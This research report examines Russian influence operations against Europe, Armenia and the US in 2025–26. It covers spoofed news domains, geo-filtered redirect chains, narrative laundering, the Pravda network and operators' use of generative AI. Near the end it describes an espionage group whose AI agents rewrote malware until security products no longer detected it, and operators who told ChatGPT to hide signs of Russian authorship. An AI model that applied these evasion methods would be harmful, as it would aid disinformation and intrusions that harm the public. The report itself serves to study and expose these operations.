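In 2026 Russian propagandists took advantage of stray Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia and Estonia. On 25 March drones apparently heading for targets in Russia crashed in both countries, and on 7 May others hit an empty oil depot in Rēzekne, in eastern Latvia. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) reports that the day after the first crashes, Mash, a Telegram channel linked to the Kremlin, claimed that the Baltic states had officially opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks on Russia. State television repeated the claim, and senior Russian officials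 used it to threaten the three Baltic states with a military response.

The DFRLab researchers then looked for international coverage in the week after each incident, leaving out posts in Russian and Latvian. They found 795 mentions of the March crash in Latvia and 2,496 of the May one. In March, 51.8 per cent of the posts came from Russian sources, framed Ukraine or NATO in a hostile and emotional way, or did both. In May, 45.6 per cent did.

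In both months Estonian was among the languages in which such posts predominated, but the researchers checked and found that this was a result of their own search terms, not of what Estonians were reading. They had searched for Latvian place names, so their search missed Estonian news coverage of the drones that fell in Estonia. Most of the Estonian posts it did find were copies of Russian material from outlets such as the Pravda network. The Finnish result was misleading for a similar reason. Few published counts include such a check, and there is no reason to think that other monitoring projects are free of these errors.

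The study also shows that an operation about one country may have its audience in another. In Spanish, Portuguese and French, most hostile sources addressed people in Latin America and Africa, and the story did not reach mainstream audiences in NATO countries. The exception within Europe was Italian, in which a pro-Kremlin journalist spread a false report that a drone had hit a Latvian passenger train. An analyst could record all this as an attack on Latvia, on NATO, or on opinion in Brazil and Cameroon, and each choice would produce a different ranking of targets.

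By September Storm-1516 had joined in, and DFRLab reported that it was trying to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. The first theme would suit an old campaign against NATO, and the second a campaign about the war. In October, Euronews' *How Russia targets Baltics' elections from fake NATO deaths to Epstein* (2026) described false stories spread around elections in the region about dead NATO soldiers, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and drones. At the end of that month Disinfo Digest's *Rosyjska propaganda nasila ataki na suwerenność i integralność terytorialną państw bałtyckich* (2026), a bulletin from a Polish foundation, noted that Russian propagandists were again questioning the Baltic states' borders and the historical basis of their statehood.

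That last theme has little to do with aid to Kyiv, and it fits Google's idea of a return to older aims better than most of the evidence does. But the claim about Ukrainian attacks was still circulating. In late November, *Кремль пытается втянуть страны Балтии в войну на информационном фронте* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that a campaign accusing the Baltic states of helping Ukraine attack Russia had produced about 2.58 billion "contacts". About six million people live in the three countries, so this total can only be a sum of possible exposures and doesn't show how many people saw the claim.

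### Armenia and Bulgaria

Russia's aim in Armenia, which held a parliamentary election in June 2026, is the clearest example of one that does not depend on the war in Ukraine. Armenia's government had passed a law declaring the country's wish to join the EU, frozen its participation in Russia's military alliance and drafted a peace agreement with Azerbaijan without Moscow's help. Russia would have had reason to oppose all this even if it had never invaded Ukraine.

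The EEAS found the first Storm-1516 material against Armenia in April 2025, more than a year before the vote. Much of it reused claims that operators had made about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. They accused both her and the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of corruption, exploiting minors and serving foreign powers. They also claimed that Sandu would lose Moldova to Romania and that Pashinyan would lose Armenia to Turkey and Azerbaijan. DFRLab found that Evrazia, a sanctioned Russian organisation, had also used methods from Moldova in Armenia.

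Pro-Russia messaging about Armenia also refers to Ukraine. In December 2025, DFRLab described pro-Russia channels spreading a "Ukrainization" narrative in response to Armenia's change of foreign policy. As the name suggests, it warned that a country that turns away from Moscow may share Ukraine's fate.

The EEAS also observed that operators often published the stories about Sandu and Pashinyan in Western European languages rather than in Romanian, Armenian or Russian. It concluded that they wanted to turn wider European audiences against these leaders as well as to influence voters. Some incidents in the Armenian and Moldovan totals may therefore have been meant mainly for readers in France or Germany.

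DFRLab found that Kremlin-aligned actors used several languages to spread claims of EU interference and censorship before Bulgaria's 2026 elections. In March, the EEAS had listed Bulgaria, Hungary, Latvia, Estonia, Sweden and Denmark among the member states whose elections might attract interference.

Elections affect any ranking of targets. Nearly half the incidents that the EEAS recorded in 2025 followed a particular event, such as a vote or breaking news. Moldova had 94 incidents largely because it voted that year. When a country moves up or down such a list, it makes sense to check first whether it was holding an election.

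### Are attacks on the West part of the war?

Huet and colleagues attribute the attacks on France and Germany to the two countries' support for Ukraine. They cite figures from the Kiel Institute, a German think tank that tracks aid to Ukraine. American aid fell by 99 per cent during 2025, while European military aid was 67 per cent above its average for 2022 to 2024. Storm-1516's claims also shifted from the United States to Europe. If this explanation is right, the operation was targeting the countries that supplied Ukraine with money and weapons, and Google would be wrong to treat attacks on Western Europe as a sign that operators were shifting their focus away from the war.

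The timing of some claims supports this. In November 2025 a fake version of the *Daily Express* website reported that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had injured an airport worker while flying his private plane. Two days later the German parliament passed a budget that raised aid to Ukraine for 2026 by €3 billion. NewsGuard found that claims about France also tended to follow public gestures of support for Kyiv. The French pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Emmanuel Macron, the French president, speaks about Ukraine so often that a false story in almost any week could look like a response.

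Elections could also explain these figures. The United States held a presidential election in 2024, when NewsGuard counted 11 claims against the country, and had no national election in 2025, when NewsGuard counted one. Germany elected a new parliament in 2025. Two years of data are too few to separate the effect of aid from the effect of elections.

The content of the claims does not show whether the targets have changed. Of the 21 stories about France since January 2025, ten attacked Macron or his wife personally. One alleged that he had lost a testicle in a jet-ski accident and another that he had an IQ of 89. Such smears hurt Macron both as an ally of Ukraine and as a leader of the EU. A French official who tracks such operations told NewsGuard that Storm-1516 sought to tarnish Ukrainians and support Putin, but also "to weaken our morale", an aim closer to Google's view.

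EEAS and CCD's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), published in the same month as Google's report, also supports the war explanation. The study, which the EEAS produced with Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, covers operations against Ukraine's bid to join the EU. It concludes that Russia kept targeting Ukrainians steadily while devoting "a growing share of resources" to audiences in the EU and elsewhere. This is probably because most Ukrainians already favour membership, so opinion inside the EU matters more to the outcome. The messages varied by country. Germans read that Ukraine was to blame for their economic troubles, the French read about Ukrainian corruption, and Poles read that refugees were dangerous. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, Russian outlets accused Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, of ordering his security service to disrupt the vote.

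This describes a shift in audience but not in aim, which is roughly the opposite of what Google reported. However, EEAS and CCD looked only for material connected with Ukraine's accession, so they could not have found growth in operations unrelated to Ukraine. CCD is also a Ukrainian government body, and with the country at war it has an interest in showing Europeans that they are targets too. EEAS and CCD inferred how resources were used from published material, without evidence from Russian budgets.

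A simpler possibility is that Russia never stopped targeting the West. Storm-1516 made 23 claims against the United States, France and Germany in 2024. That year, RT was also secretly paying American influencers through Tenet, and the Justice Department was seizing Doppelganger's domains. On the day of the American election in November 2024, DFRLab reported that US intelligence agencies were on high alert for foreign influence operations to intensify over the following days and weeks. Google says operators focused almost exclusively on Ukraine in this period. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Information War in the Baltic States* (2026) describes the three Baltic countries as testing grounds for Russian information warfare, so it is hard to see the attacks of autumn 2026 as a comeback.

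Google could plausibly argue that operations against American voters in 2024 were about Ukraine, because the election would decide how much aid Kyiv received. But then targeting American voters in 2026 would not by itself show a turn away from Ukraine. Google would also need to show that the messages had changed.

The evidence best fits a continuing effort with changing priorities. Russia targeted Western countries throughout the war, increased its operations against France and Germany in 2025, and shifted its attention among Moldova, Armenia and other countries as elections approached. Support for Ukraine probably explains part of the increase in France and Germany, but much less of the activity in Armenia. The United States is the most useful test of this explanation. If Storm-1516 chooses its targets mainly by how much aid they give Ukraine, it had little reason to return to the United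 States after American aid stopped, even for the November 2026 midterm elections.

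## How do the fake news sites and stolen media brands work?

The campaigns change targets from one election to the next but keep using the same few methods. Doppelganger copies real newspapers, Storm-1516 hides where its stories come from, and the Pravda network republishes material in bulk.

All three methods make propaganda look like news. Most people would ignore an accusation from an anonymous account, but some will believe it or share it if it seems to come from a newspaper. The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025) describes a fake news website that accused Volodymyr Zelensky of paying Western reporters to tarnish Donald Trump. Researchers told the paper that such sites are meant to damage trust in the mainstream media as well as Ukraine. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) adds that operators gain even when someone exposes a fake, because viewers learn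 that they can't trust a familiar logo. This is plausible, but Novaknown offers no evidence that trust in the copied outlets has fallen.

NewsGuard (2025) found that covert operations had overtaken Russia's official media as the largest source of false claims about the war, and that RT and Sputnik together spread only 15 such claims in 2025. After the EU banned the two broadcasters, Europeans were more likely to read a story if it reached them under another name.

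### Copying a real newspaper

Doppelganger began in May 2022. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a non-profit group, and the Swedish foundation Qurium exposed it that September, following leads from two German news outlets. Its articles denied that Russian troops had massacred civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and warned Germans, Italians, French, Latvians and Britons that sanctions on Russia would ruin their lives.

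To make a copy, the operators register a web address that resembles the real one, usually by keeping the newspaper's name and changing the ending. For example, Novaknown reports that VIGINUM documented a fake *Le Monde* page whose address ended in ".com.co" instead of ".fr". The operators then copy the design of a real page, including its logo and menus, and replace the article with their own. They can leave the other links pointing to the real newspaper, so a reader who clicks the sports section arrives at the real site. Some fakes also carry the name of a real reporter. A *Le Monde* journalist whose name appeared on one said, "I have absolutely nothing to do with this content."

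Hardly anyone would find such a page on their own, so the operators post links from fake accounts on Facebook and X and buy online advertisements. The link in a post generally leads to a throwaway address, which forwards the reader's browser to the copy, sometimes through several more addresses. A platform that has blocked the copy may not recognise the throwaway address. The forwarding page can also check which country a visitor is in, show the article only to people in the target country, and send everyone else to a harmless page. A researcher in Brussels who tests a link aimed at Germans may therefore see nothing suspicious.

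The contractors copy real outlets and also invent new ones, which lack an established reputation but don't prompt complaints from an impersonated newspaper. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024), which draws on the Justice Department's affidavit from that year, describes sites aimed at specific American audiences, including Jewish Americans, LGBTQ+ people and agricultural workers in Texas. Some of these sites mixed partisan articles with material from real sources, including Chinese state media.

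After an article circulates, the contractor reports to its client. Lyndell found a Social Design Agency folder intended for the Presidential Administration that contained reposts of a false story about "Zelensky's yacht" and articles debunking it. The agency presented even refutations as proof of its work. The same folder held reports on Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris in November 2023, and on a fake video in which Turkish nationalists threatened visitors to the Paris Olympics.

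However, the yacht story may not have been the agency's own work. It appeared in the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, which cited documents from a "Mediterranean Association of Yacht Brokers", and in English on DC Weekly, a fake news site that John Mark Dougan founded. Lyndell attributes it to Doppelganger. But Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, attribute a made-up story about two Zelensky yachts to Storm-1516, and Dougan's sites mostly serve that campaign. Perhaps the two teams worked together, or perhaps the agency claimed another team's success as its own. The second explanation would fit Thomas Rid's conclusion from an earlier leak that the agency mainly wanted to impress officials.

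Novaknown reports that Doppelganger has slowed sharply since 2024, though DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes its network of sites as continuously active from 2022 into 2026. Other operators have taken up the method. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, noted that CopyCop, the network of sites Dougan runs, had also begun to impersonate media outlets.

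### Hiding where a story came from

Storm-1516 relies on a method that Clemson University professors Linvill and Warren, whose team first identified the campaign, call narrative laundering. Operators place a false story somewhere obscure and move it step by step into ordinary conversation, each step taking it further from its source. According to NewsGuard, a story typically begins with a self-described journalist or whistleblower who claims to have proof of corruption and shows forged documents. The account that posts the claim has few followers, but dozens of obscure pro-Kremlin sites repeat it, followed by Russian state media and sometimes mainstream outlets.

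Linvill and Warren traced one video almost from start to finish. It shows masked men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed in a Trump T-shirt and a red hat. The uniforms have no unit badges and the background has no landmarks, so nobody could work out who the men were or where they filmed it. In late October 2024, a new account posted the video on a Russian-language channel on Discord, a chat service. A fake Telegram channel posted it next, followed by a Ukrainian separatist politician and a site called Pravda En, which is probably the Pravda network's English edition.

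The video reached a Western audience on 7 November, two days after the American presidential election, when it appeared on the X account MyLordBebo and on a Telegram channel connected to Chay Bowes, an Irish journalist employed by Russian state media. Linvill and Warren believe that both belong to a network recruited by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin's circle set up. MyLordBebo's post received nearly 100,000 views. Twenty-six minutes after that post, a larger pro-Russian account shared the video with a call to "defund" Ukraine, and its post had 12.4 million views within about a day.

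The video's path is well documented, but it is less certain who made it. Linvill and Warren say only that they "believe" Storm-1516 did, and they give no direct evidence of who filmed it. They base this belief largely on the route the video took and on the accounts that shared it, which had often posted Storm-1516's stories before.

Ideally for the operators, a story ends up being repeated by someone with real authority. Shortly after the yacht story appeared, two Republican senators, Thom Tillis and JD Vance, and a congresswoman, Marjorie Taylor Greene, were repeating versions of it. Vance asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose their Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. The planted story was about Zelensky himself, but listeners heard Vance's version from an American senator and had no reason to connect it to a Russian website.

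### A European case: Armenia before the vote

The best-documented European example is the campaign against Armenia before its June 2026 election. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 false stories, the websites that carried them and more than 1,650 posts on X.

One of the stories accused the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of "economic terrorism" against his own country and attributed the accusation to unnamed American journalists. On 13 May someone uploaded the same picture to fifteen Armenian-language news sites within about 45 minutes. The image file had a different random name on each site, which makes copies harder to find by searching for the filename. All eighteen sites in the group eventually carried the same article under web addresses with the same ending, so a reader looking for a second source would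 have found the story on seventeen other sites.

These sites looked independent. They used sixteen different designs, and some listed staff journalists, although DFRLab could find no real reporters with those names. But until that day in May, the image file names on all eighteen used the same unusual selection of letters and digits, a pattern that DFRLab did not find on 43 other Armenian news sites. The sites also shared 476 identical image files. The most likely explanation is that one publishing tool supplied them all.

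Another group of sites, in English, French and Armenian, posed as Armenian, French, Canadian and British outlets. DFRLab scored the similarity of their page structures from 0 to 100, where unrelated sites usually score below 50. An Armenian site and a supposed Toronto newspaper scored 88. The operators had evidently built one site and reused it under different names. On three of the sites, Russian words such as "заявил" ("stated") appeared in otherwise fluent Armenian sentences, some with Armenian grammatical endings attached. The text was probably translated automatically, since a person writing in Armenian would be unlikely to do this.

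One of the addresses had belonged to an Armenian news company until 2019, and another to a travel agency. New owners registered both in autumn 2025 through an intermediary that concealed their names. DFRLab suggests the operators wanted old addresses because search engines tend to rank established sites above new ones.

A core group of accounts on X then spread the stories, posting near-identical messages about one after another. The busiest took part in 26 of the 45 campaigns. It had published more than 373,000 posts in about three years, and almost all of its posts in 2026 were reposts. At least seven accounts came from a commercial marketing network that had spread Storm-1516's stories before Hungary's election in April. Many of the network's members had links to Nigeria or other African countries. During Moldova's 2025 election, operators had also used fan accounts named after celebrities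 such as Ivanka Trump, according to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*.

The accounts often cited "Turkish media reports" to make a story look confirmed. These outlets were real, with their own audiences and politics, and more than half of the stories that DFRLab analysed had appeared in them first. DFRLab found no technical link between them and no evidence that they were knowingly taking part. An editor may have printed a story because it suited the paper's views. VIGINUM and another research group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, see a wider shift from fake sites that investigators can easily identify to placing stories in genuine foreign outlets. This makes the operators harder to catch, because the accounts that spread the story can cite a real newspaper.

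DFRLab concludes that the campaign mainly aimed to influence how foreigners saw Armenia, because 91 per cent of the posts in a sample of fifteen campaigns were in English. This is probably true of the posts on X, but the eighteen sites published in Armenian, so the operators probably wanted Armenian readers too. They may have used X to reach foreigners and the sites to reach Armenians at home and abroad.

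The method often fails. In July 2026 false reports began to circulate about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister running for president in 2027. InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), which summarises an article in *Le Figaro*, reports that French officials blamed Storm-1516, but that the story did not spread widely and was easy to refute. Operators can invent a witness and create a website, but they still need people with real followings to share the story.

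The attempts continued in France. The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) describes forged documents, AI-generated voices and false social media posts targeting Philippe and Raphaël Glucksmann, a Kremlin critic who was expected to run. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja już wybrała prezydenta Francji* (2026) describes a video made to look like the work of the French news site Blast. It imitated the faces and voices of the well-known journalists Edwy Plenel and Salomé Saqué.

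VIGINUM had counted 77 Storm-1516 operations by March 2025 and at least 205 by July 2026. The average rose from about four a month before March 2025 to nearly eight a month afterward, though VIGINUM may also have become better at finding them.

### Republishing in bulk

The Pravda network uses software to collect new items from Russian state media and pro-Russia Telegram channels, translate them and publish them on sites for readers of each language. It does not need actors or forged documents, and its sites do not usually pretend to be a particular newspaper. A reader in France who follows a link to one of the sites finds what looks like a French summary of the news but is largely translated Russian state media.

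NewsGuard had identified 280 of these sites, in dozens of languages, by December 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025). The usual estimate of their output is 3.6 million articles a year. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, gives a rate of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and reports that NewsGuard considers this "highly likely" to be too low. The number of articles is a poor guide to the number of readers, because many are the same item in different languages and some may have no human readers at all, although search engines and chatbots can still find them.

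The network also helps the other campaigns. Euromaidan Press says it amplifies Storm-1516's claims, and the mannequin video seems to have passed through it before reaching X. Once a story is on a Pravda site, people can share it with a headline and a link, which look more respectable than an anonymous Telegram message.

Other sites also commonly republish RT's articles. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), working with the University of Amsterdam and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, searched for copies of more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023. They found republished material on roughly 400 domains, including mirror sites, fake local newspapers and sites supposedly about spirituality or men's interests. Russia does not necessarily run all of these sites, as some owners may agree with RT and others may want free articles to put next to advertisements. Either way, RT's articles reach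 people who would never visit its own site or cannot access it.

### What a site costs and how it survives a block

Chine Labbé of NewsGuard, quoted by Novaknown, says anyone with AI can set up a fake news site for free, which is a slight exaggeration because someone must still pay for a domain name and hosting. But if a site cost $50 a year, 300 sites would cost $15,000, less than one journalist's annual salary in most of the countries they target. Reusing designs saves labour, and AI can write the articles. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that GRU Unit 29155 paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools. That claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not neutral but is well placed to know.

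Getting attention probably costs more than the websites do. In May 2026 an X user posted a screenshot that seemed to show someone offering a French user €100 to share a video about Pashinyan. DFRLab could not verify it, but VIGINUM has also found that Storm-1516's operators pay accounts to post, and CNN reported that one pro-Trump user claimed to receive $100 a post. The fifteen Armenian campaigns in DFRLab's sample involved 475 posts, with 149.5 million views in total. If the operators had paid $100 for every post, they would have spent $47,500, or about 32 cents per thousand views. This estimate is rough, because they almost certainly did not pay for every post and some views may come from automated accounts, but the sums are small for a state.

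Blocking a site achieves little, partly because a new one costs so little. Governments and internet providers usually block a site's address, but this leaves the articles on the server untouched, and the operators can put them on a mirror site at another address. After losing an address, the team behind RRN, Doppelganger's sister project, kept the site's name and changed the ending. Recorded Future found CopyCop using subdomains as mirrors. An operator creates these extra addresses by adding a prefix to a name it already owns, which costs nothing. If readers arrive through forwarding links, the operators need only change where the links lead.

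A site can lose its audience even when mirrors keep it available, as Sputnik did with most of its French-language readers. This is less of a problem for Doppelganger's copies because few people visit them on purpose. Their readers arrive from a post or an advertisement, so a new address works almost as well as the old one.

### Did the theft of media brands rise by 850 per cent?

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, by Alice Lee and Madeline Roache, reported in September 2026 that Russia's impersonation of trusted media had risen by 850 per cent in a year. The figure compares the 44 fake reports NewsGuard found in the first half of 2025 with the 421 it found in the first half of 2026.

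Since March 2023, NewsGuard has found at least 906 false reports, including web articles and videos, that used the names of 163 real news outlets in 21 countries. It attributed them to Operation Overload, Storm-1516 and Doppelganger. Operators used the name of Euronews most often, in 82 fakes, followed by *Libération* with 39 and the French broadcaster BFM with 35. Eight of the fifteen most-copied outlets were French, according to Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026).

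The 850 per cent figure is not reliable, and NewsGuard has withdrawn the headline. Novaknown quotes an editor's note in which NewsGuard concedes that the figure may exaggerate the increase, because it searched less thoroughly in 2025 than in 2026. By then, Boursorama had already told French readers that impersonations had multiplied by ten.

Another estimate suggests that the 2025 count missed many fakes. The EEAS estimated that Operation Overload produced more than 700 videos that year, many of which imitated media reports, yet NewsGuard found only 44 fakes from three campaigns in the first six months. The 2026 count is probably incomplete too. Novaknown reports that Operation Overload posts around a dozen fake videos a day, or more than 2,000 in half a year, although not all of them would use a news outlet's name. Undercounting may also affect NewsGuard's finding that Operation Overload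 made more videos about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so that finding is weaker evidence of a new focus on Western Europe than it appears.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells "Brand Misinformation Monitoring", and its clients, who include advertisers and governments, have more reason to buy if impersonation is growing quickly. It is also a victim, since 25 of the 906 fakes used its name. *Russia's Latest Target* describes this impersonation as apparent retaliation for NewsGuard's work. None of this makes NewsGuard's examples false, and other groups, including VIGINUM and Euronews itself, had flagged most of the fakes that Novaknown describes. The total of 906 is a reasonable minimum, and impersonation probably increased in 2026, but nobody has shown by how much.

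## What do the operators use AI for?

Russian operators have used generative AI at every stage of their work, from choosing subjects to reporting on results, but they still do a surprising amount by hand or by plain copying. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the EEAS found AI in 27 per cent of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, a share that covers Chinese operations as well as Russian ones. The figure is probably too low, because investigators may notice a cloned voice but will rarely recognise an article that a chatbot has reworded.

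### Research and planning

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hackers and propagandists mostly use chatbots as everyone else does, to look things up and solve small technical problems. Outsiders seldom see this use because it leaves little trace in what the operators publish.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the operators of John Mark Dougan's fake news site DC Weekly had a language model score other outlets' articles for importance. The site's software sometimes published the score with the article by mistake. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority scored 75, partly because it might affect public trust in government. A story about a threat to police officers also scored 75. Wack and colleagues presume that high-scoring articles were more likely to appear on the site, but they don't know whether the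 software or a person chose them.

Other operators have hired people to do their research. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian users who were running a campaign across Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They had used ChatGPT to help set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it also seemed to target domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but local employees appear to have done most of the center's published research, apparently without knowing that Russians were behind it.

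### Writing and translation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how one operation split its writing between AI and other methods. In August 2026 the company banned a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

The users prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write social media posts, mostly in English, promoting articles on the institute's website. They told it to hide any linguistic sign that the writer was Russian. The posts went out on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, some under the institute's name and others from accounts posing as ordinary people. ChatGPT also wrote replies to real Substack users on a range of subjects, typically with a request to follow the institute's channel.

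The institute claimed that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the institute's site had published under experts' names between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copies of work already on the internet. One was a Cambridge University Press article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, which the site credited to the wrong professor. Another was a migration study by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, which the site credited to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

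The institute's own material consisted of a "sovereignty index" that scored Russia generously and marked down Western countries, and polemical reports on France, Germany, the United States and the EU. OpenAI's models did not write these either. A Slavic speaker using a translation program seems to have produced some of the site's text. An article on Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". Germans call the coalition of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition. Another company's model may have produced some of this material, since OpenAI can rule out only its own, but a recent model would probably have translated *Svetofor*.

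The operators used ChatGPT to write advertising for an institution whose website consisted mostly of stolen academic articles. Copying the articles took minutes, and real scholarship made the site look more authoritative than anything the operators were likely to generate with AI.

In a related part of the operation, one user had ChatGPT write propaganda posts in German for Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that routinely attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The operators did not always use ChatGPT to write their text. American Observer, a Telegram channel for which another user had generated a profile picture, promised its readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" in garbled English.

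AI translation makes it easier to publish in more languages, and some campaigns have done so. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, describes AI translation as a way of reaching new audiences. Operation Overload instead shifted towards English. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that English accounted for 96 per cent of the campaign's posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 69 per cent in the first. ISD thinks the operators wanted to make production faster and simpler. If so, working in several languages still took them extra effort, even with AI.

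State propaganda institutions were also among those who misused Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include the editorial desks of state media and a radio station in the Central African Republic. An established newsroom already has staff and an audience, so it can use a chatbot to speed up its work without inventing an outlet. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they cannot show how common such use is.

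### Pictures, voices and video

Operation Overload has made more visible use of AI than any other Russian campaign. Between July 2023 and June 2024, researchers at CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London non-profit, identified 230 different items from it, including pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites. They identified 587 in the eight months to May 2025, according to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* in *Wired*. Output rose from about 19 items a month to about 73, and the number of videos grew from 150 to 367. The researchers attributed the increase to free consumer AI tools, and said the campaign had used AI to help make most of the newer items.

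AI probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Videos made up 65 per cent of the items in the earlier period and 63 per cent in the later one, so the other items, which include QR codes and fake websites, grew about as fast. If voice cloning and image generators alone had driven the growth, the formats that depend on them would probably have grown faster than the rest. The operators may also have had more staff or money, and the researchers may have become better at finding their work.

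The best-known fake from this period cloned the voice of Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier. The operators took a real video from the university's YouTube channel, in which Bourdon talked about winning a social science prize, and replaced the sound with the cloned voice. They posted the new version on X in February 2025. In it, Bourdon seemed to encourage Germans to riot and to vote for the AfD.

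The operators were still using this kind of method a year later. In May 2026 GTIG described videos that began with part of a real news report featuring a journalist, then cut to a montage with a voiceover that sounded like the same journalist. GTIG suspected voice cloning because the match was so close. The operators don't have to fake any lip movements, because the journalist's face is off the screen by the time the false message starts.

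CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted more than 180 people and institutions whose identities the campaign had used. But cloned voices of real people may be a small part of its output. ISD found that only 7 per cent of the campaign's posts in the second quarter of 2025 impersonated individuals, down 30 percentage points from the previous quarter. Posts that impersonated media organisations rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and copying an organisation's logo doesn't require AI. The videos still had AI voiceovers, which ISD used as one sign that a post belonged to the campaign, but an AI voiceover doesn't have to imitate a real person.

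The campaign also generated still pictures, some of which appeared to show Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. An image-analysis program gave a 99 per cent likelihood that several had come from Flux, a generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs, and the researchers produced very similar pictures from prompts such as "angry Muslim men". When the campaign moved to TikTok in May 2025, its accounts posed as journalists and used professional-style headshots that looked AI-generated.

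The researchers found that the text of Operation Overload's emails to journalists and fact-checkers was not AI-generated, although writing them was the easiest task to automate. The campaign emails them its own fakes and asks them to investigate, in the hope that they will publish the material, if only to debunk it. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024, while CheckFirst counted just over 700. The two figures agree if the campaign sent each of about 700 messages to about 240 addresses, which would make 168,000.

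The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes AI-generated and AI-altered footage showing Russian forces in control of places they have not taken. The altered footage appears to be a grassroots effort by several Russian military bloggers and others. It serves the Kremlin by making the Ukrainian front look close to collapse.

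### Software and management

Influence operators also ask chatbots to help them write software. GTIG considered this one of the two areas where they had made the most progress by May 2026, along with narrated audio on contentious political topics. It did not describe the tools they had built.

Such software might be used to run many fake accounts, as in an earlier case. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a bot farm led by an editor at RT. GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm* reports that the operation had run since at least 2022 and used generative AI to spread disinformation through invented people on X. Investigators looked into about 1,000 accounts. Writing biographies and opinions for that many invented people would once have taken a large staff.

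The second user in the Burke Institute case did office work with ChatGPT. This person generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. OpenAI does not say who read the summaries. They would be useful to a manager who does not know German or Polish, or to a contractor who has to show a client results, as the Social Design Agency does.

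Russian hackers have handed much more of their work to AI. Anthropic describes an espionage group, probably the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected the malware, the agents rewrote it and tested it again until it went undetected. Other automated routines registered web domains, set up servers and sent deceptive emails. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

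A fake news network also needs domains, servers and a way to send many messages, so an influence operator could use most of this. The users in the Burke Institute case used AI much more simply, asking a chatbot for one post or one logo at a time.

### What changed when DC Weekly adopted AI

These cases show how operators used AI but reveal little about its effect, because there is usually no earlier period to compare with. Wack and colleagues could make that comparison for DC Weekly. They downloaded almost everything the site had published before anyone exposed it publicly, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

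Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles word for word, largely from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article from the first day of the new wording carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News. The site also published other notes by accident, which showed that the model had been told to be cynical about NATO and the American government and to favour Donald Trump and the Republicans.

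The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change. Its output had slumped in the two months beforehand, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slump as their baseline, which makes the figure more trustworthy. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden jump at the changeover date, and found a significant increase in weekly output. That test is less convincing because the slump just before the changeover makes any jump look larger. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

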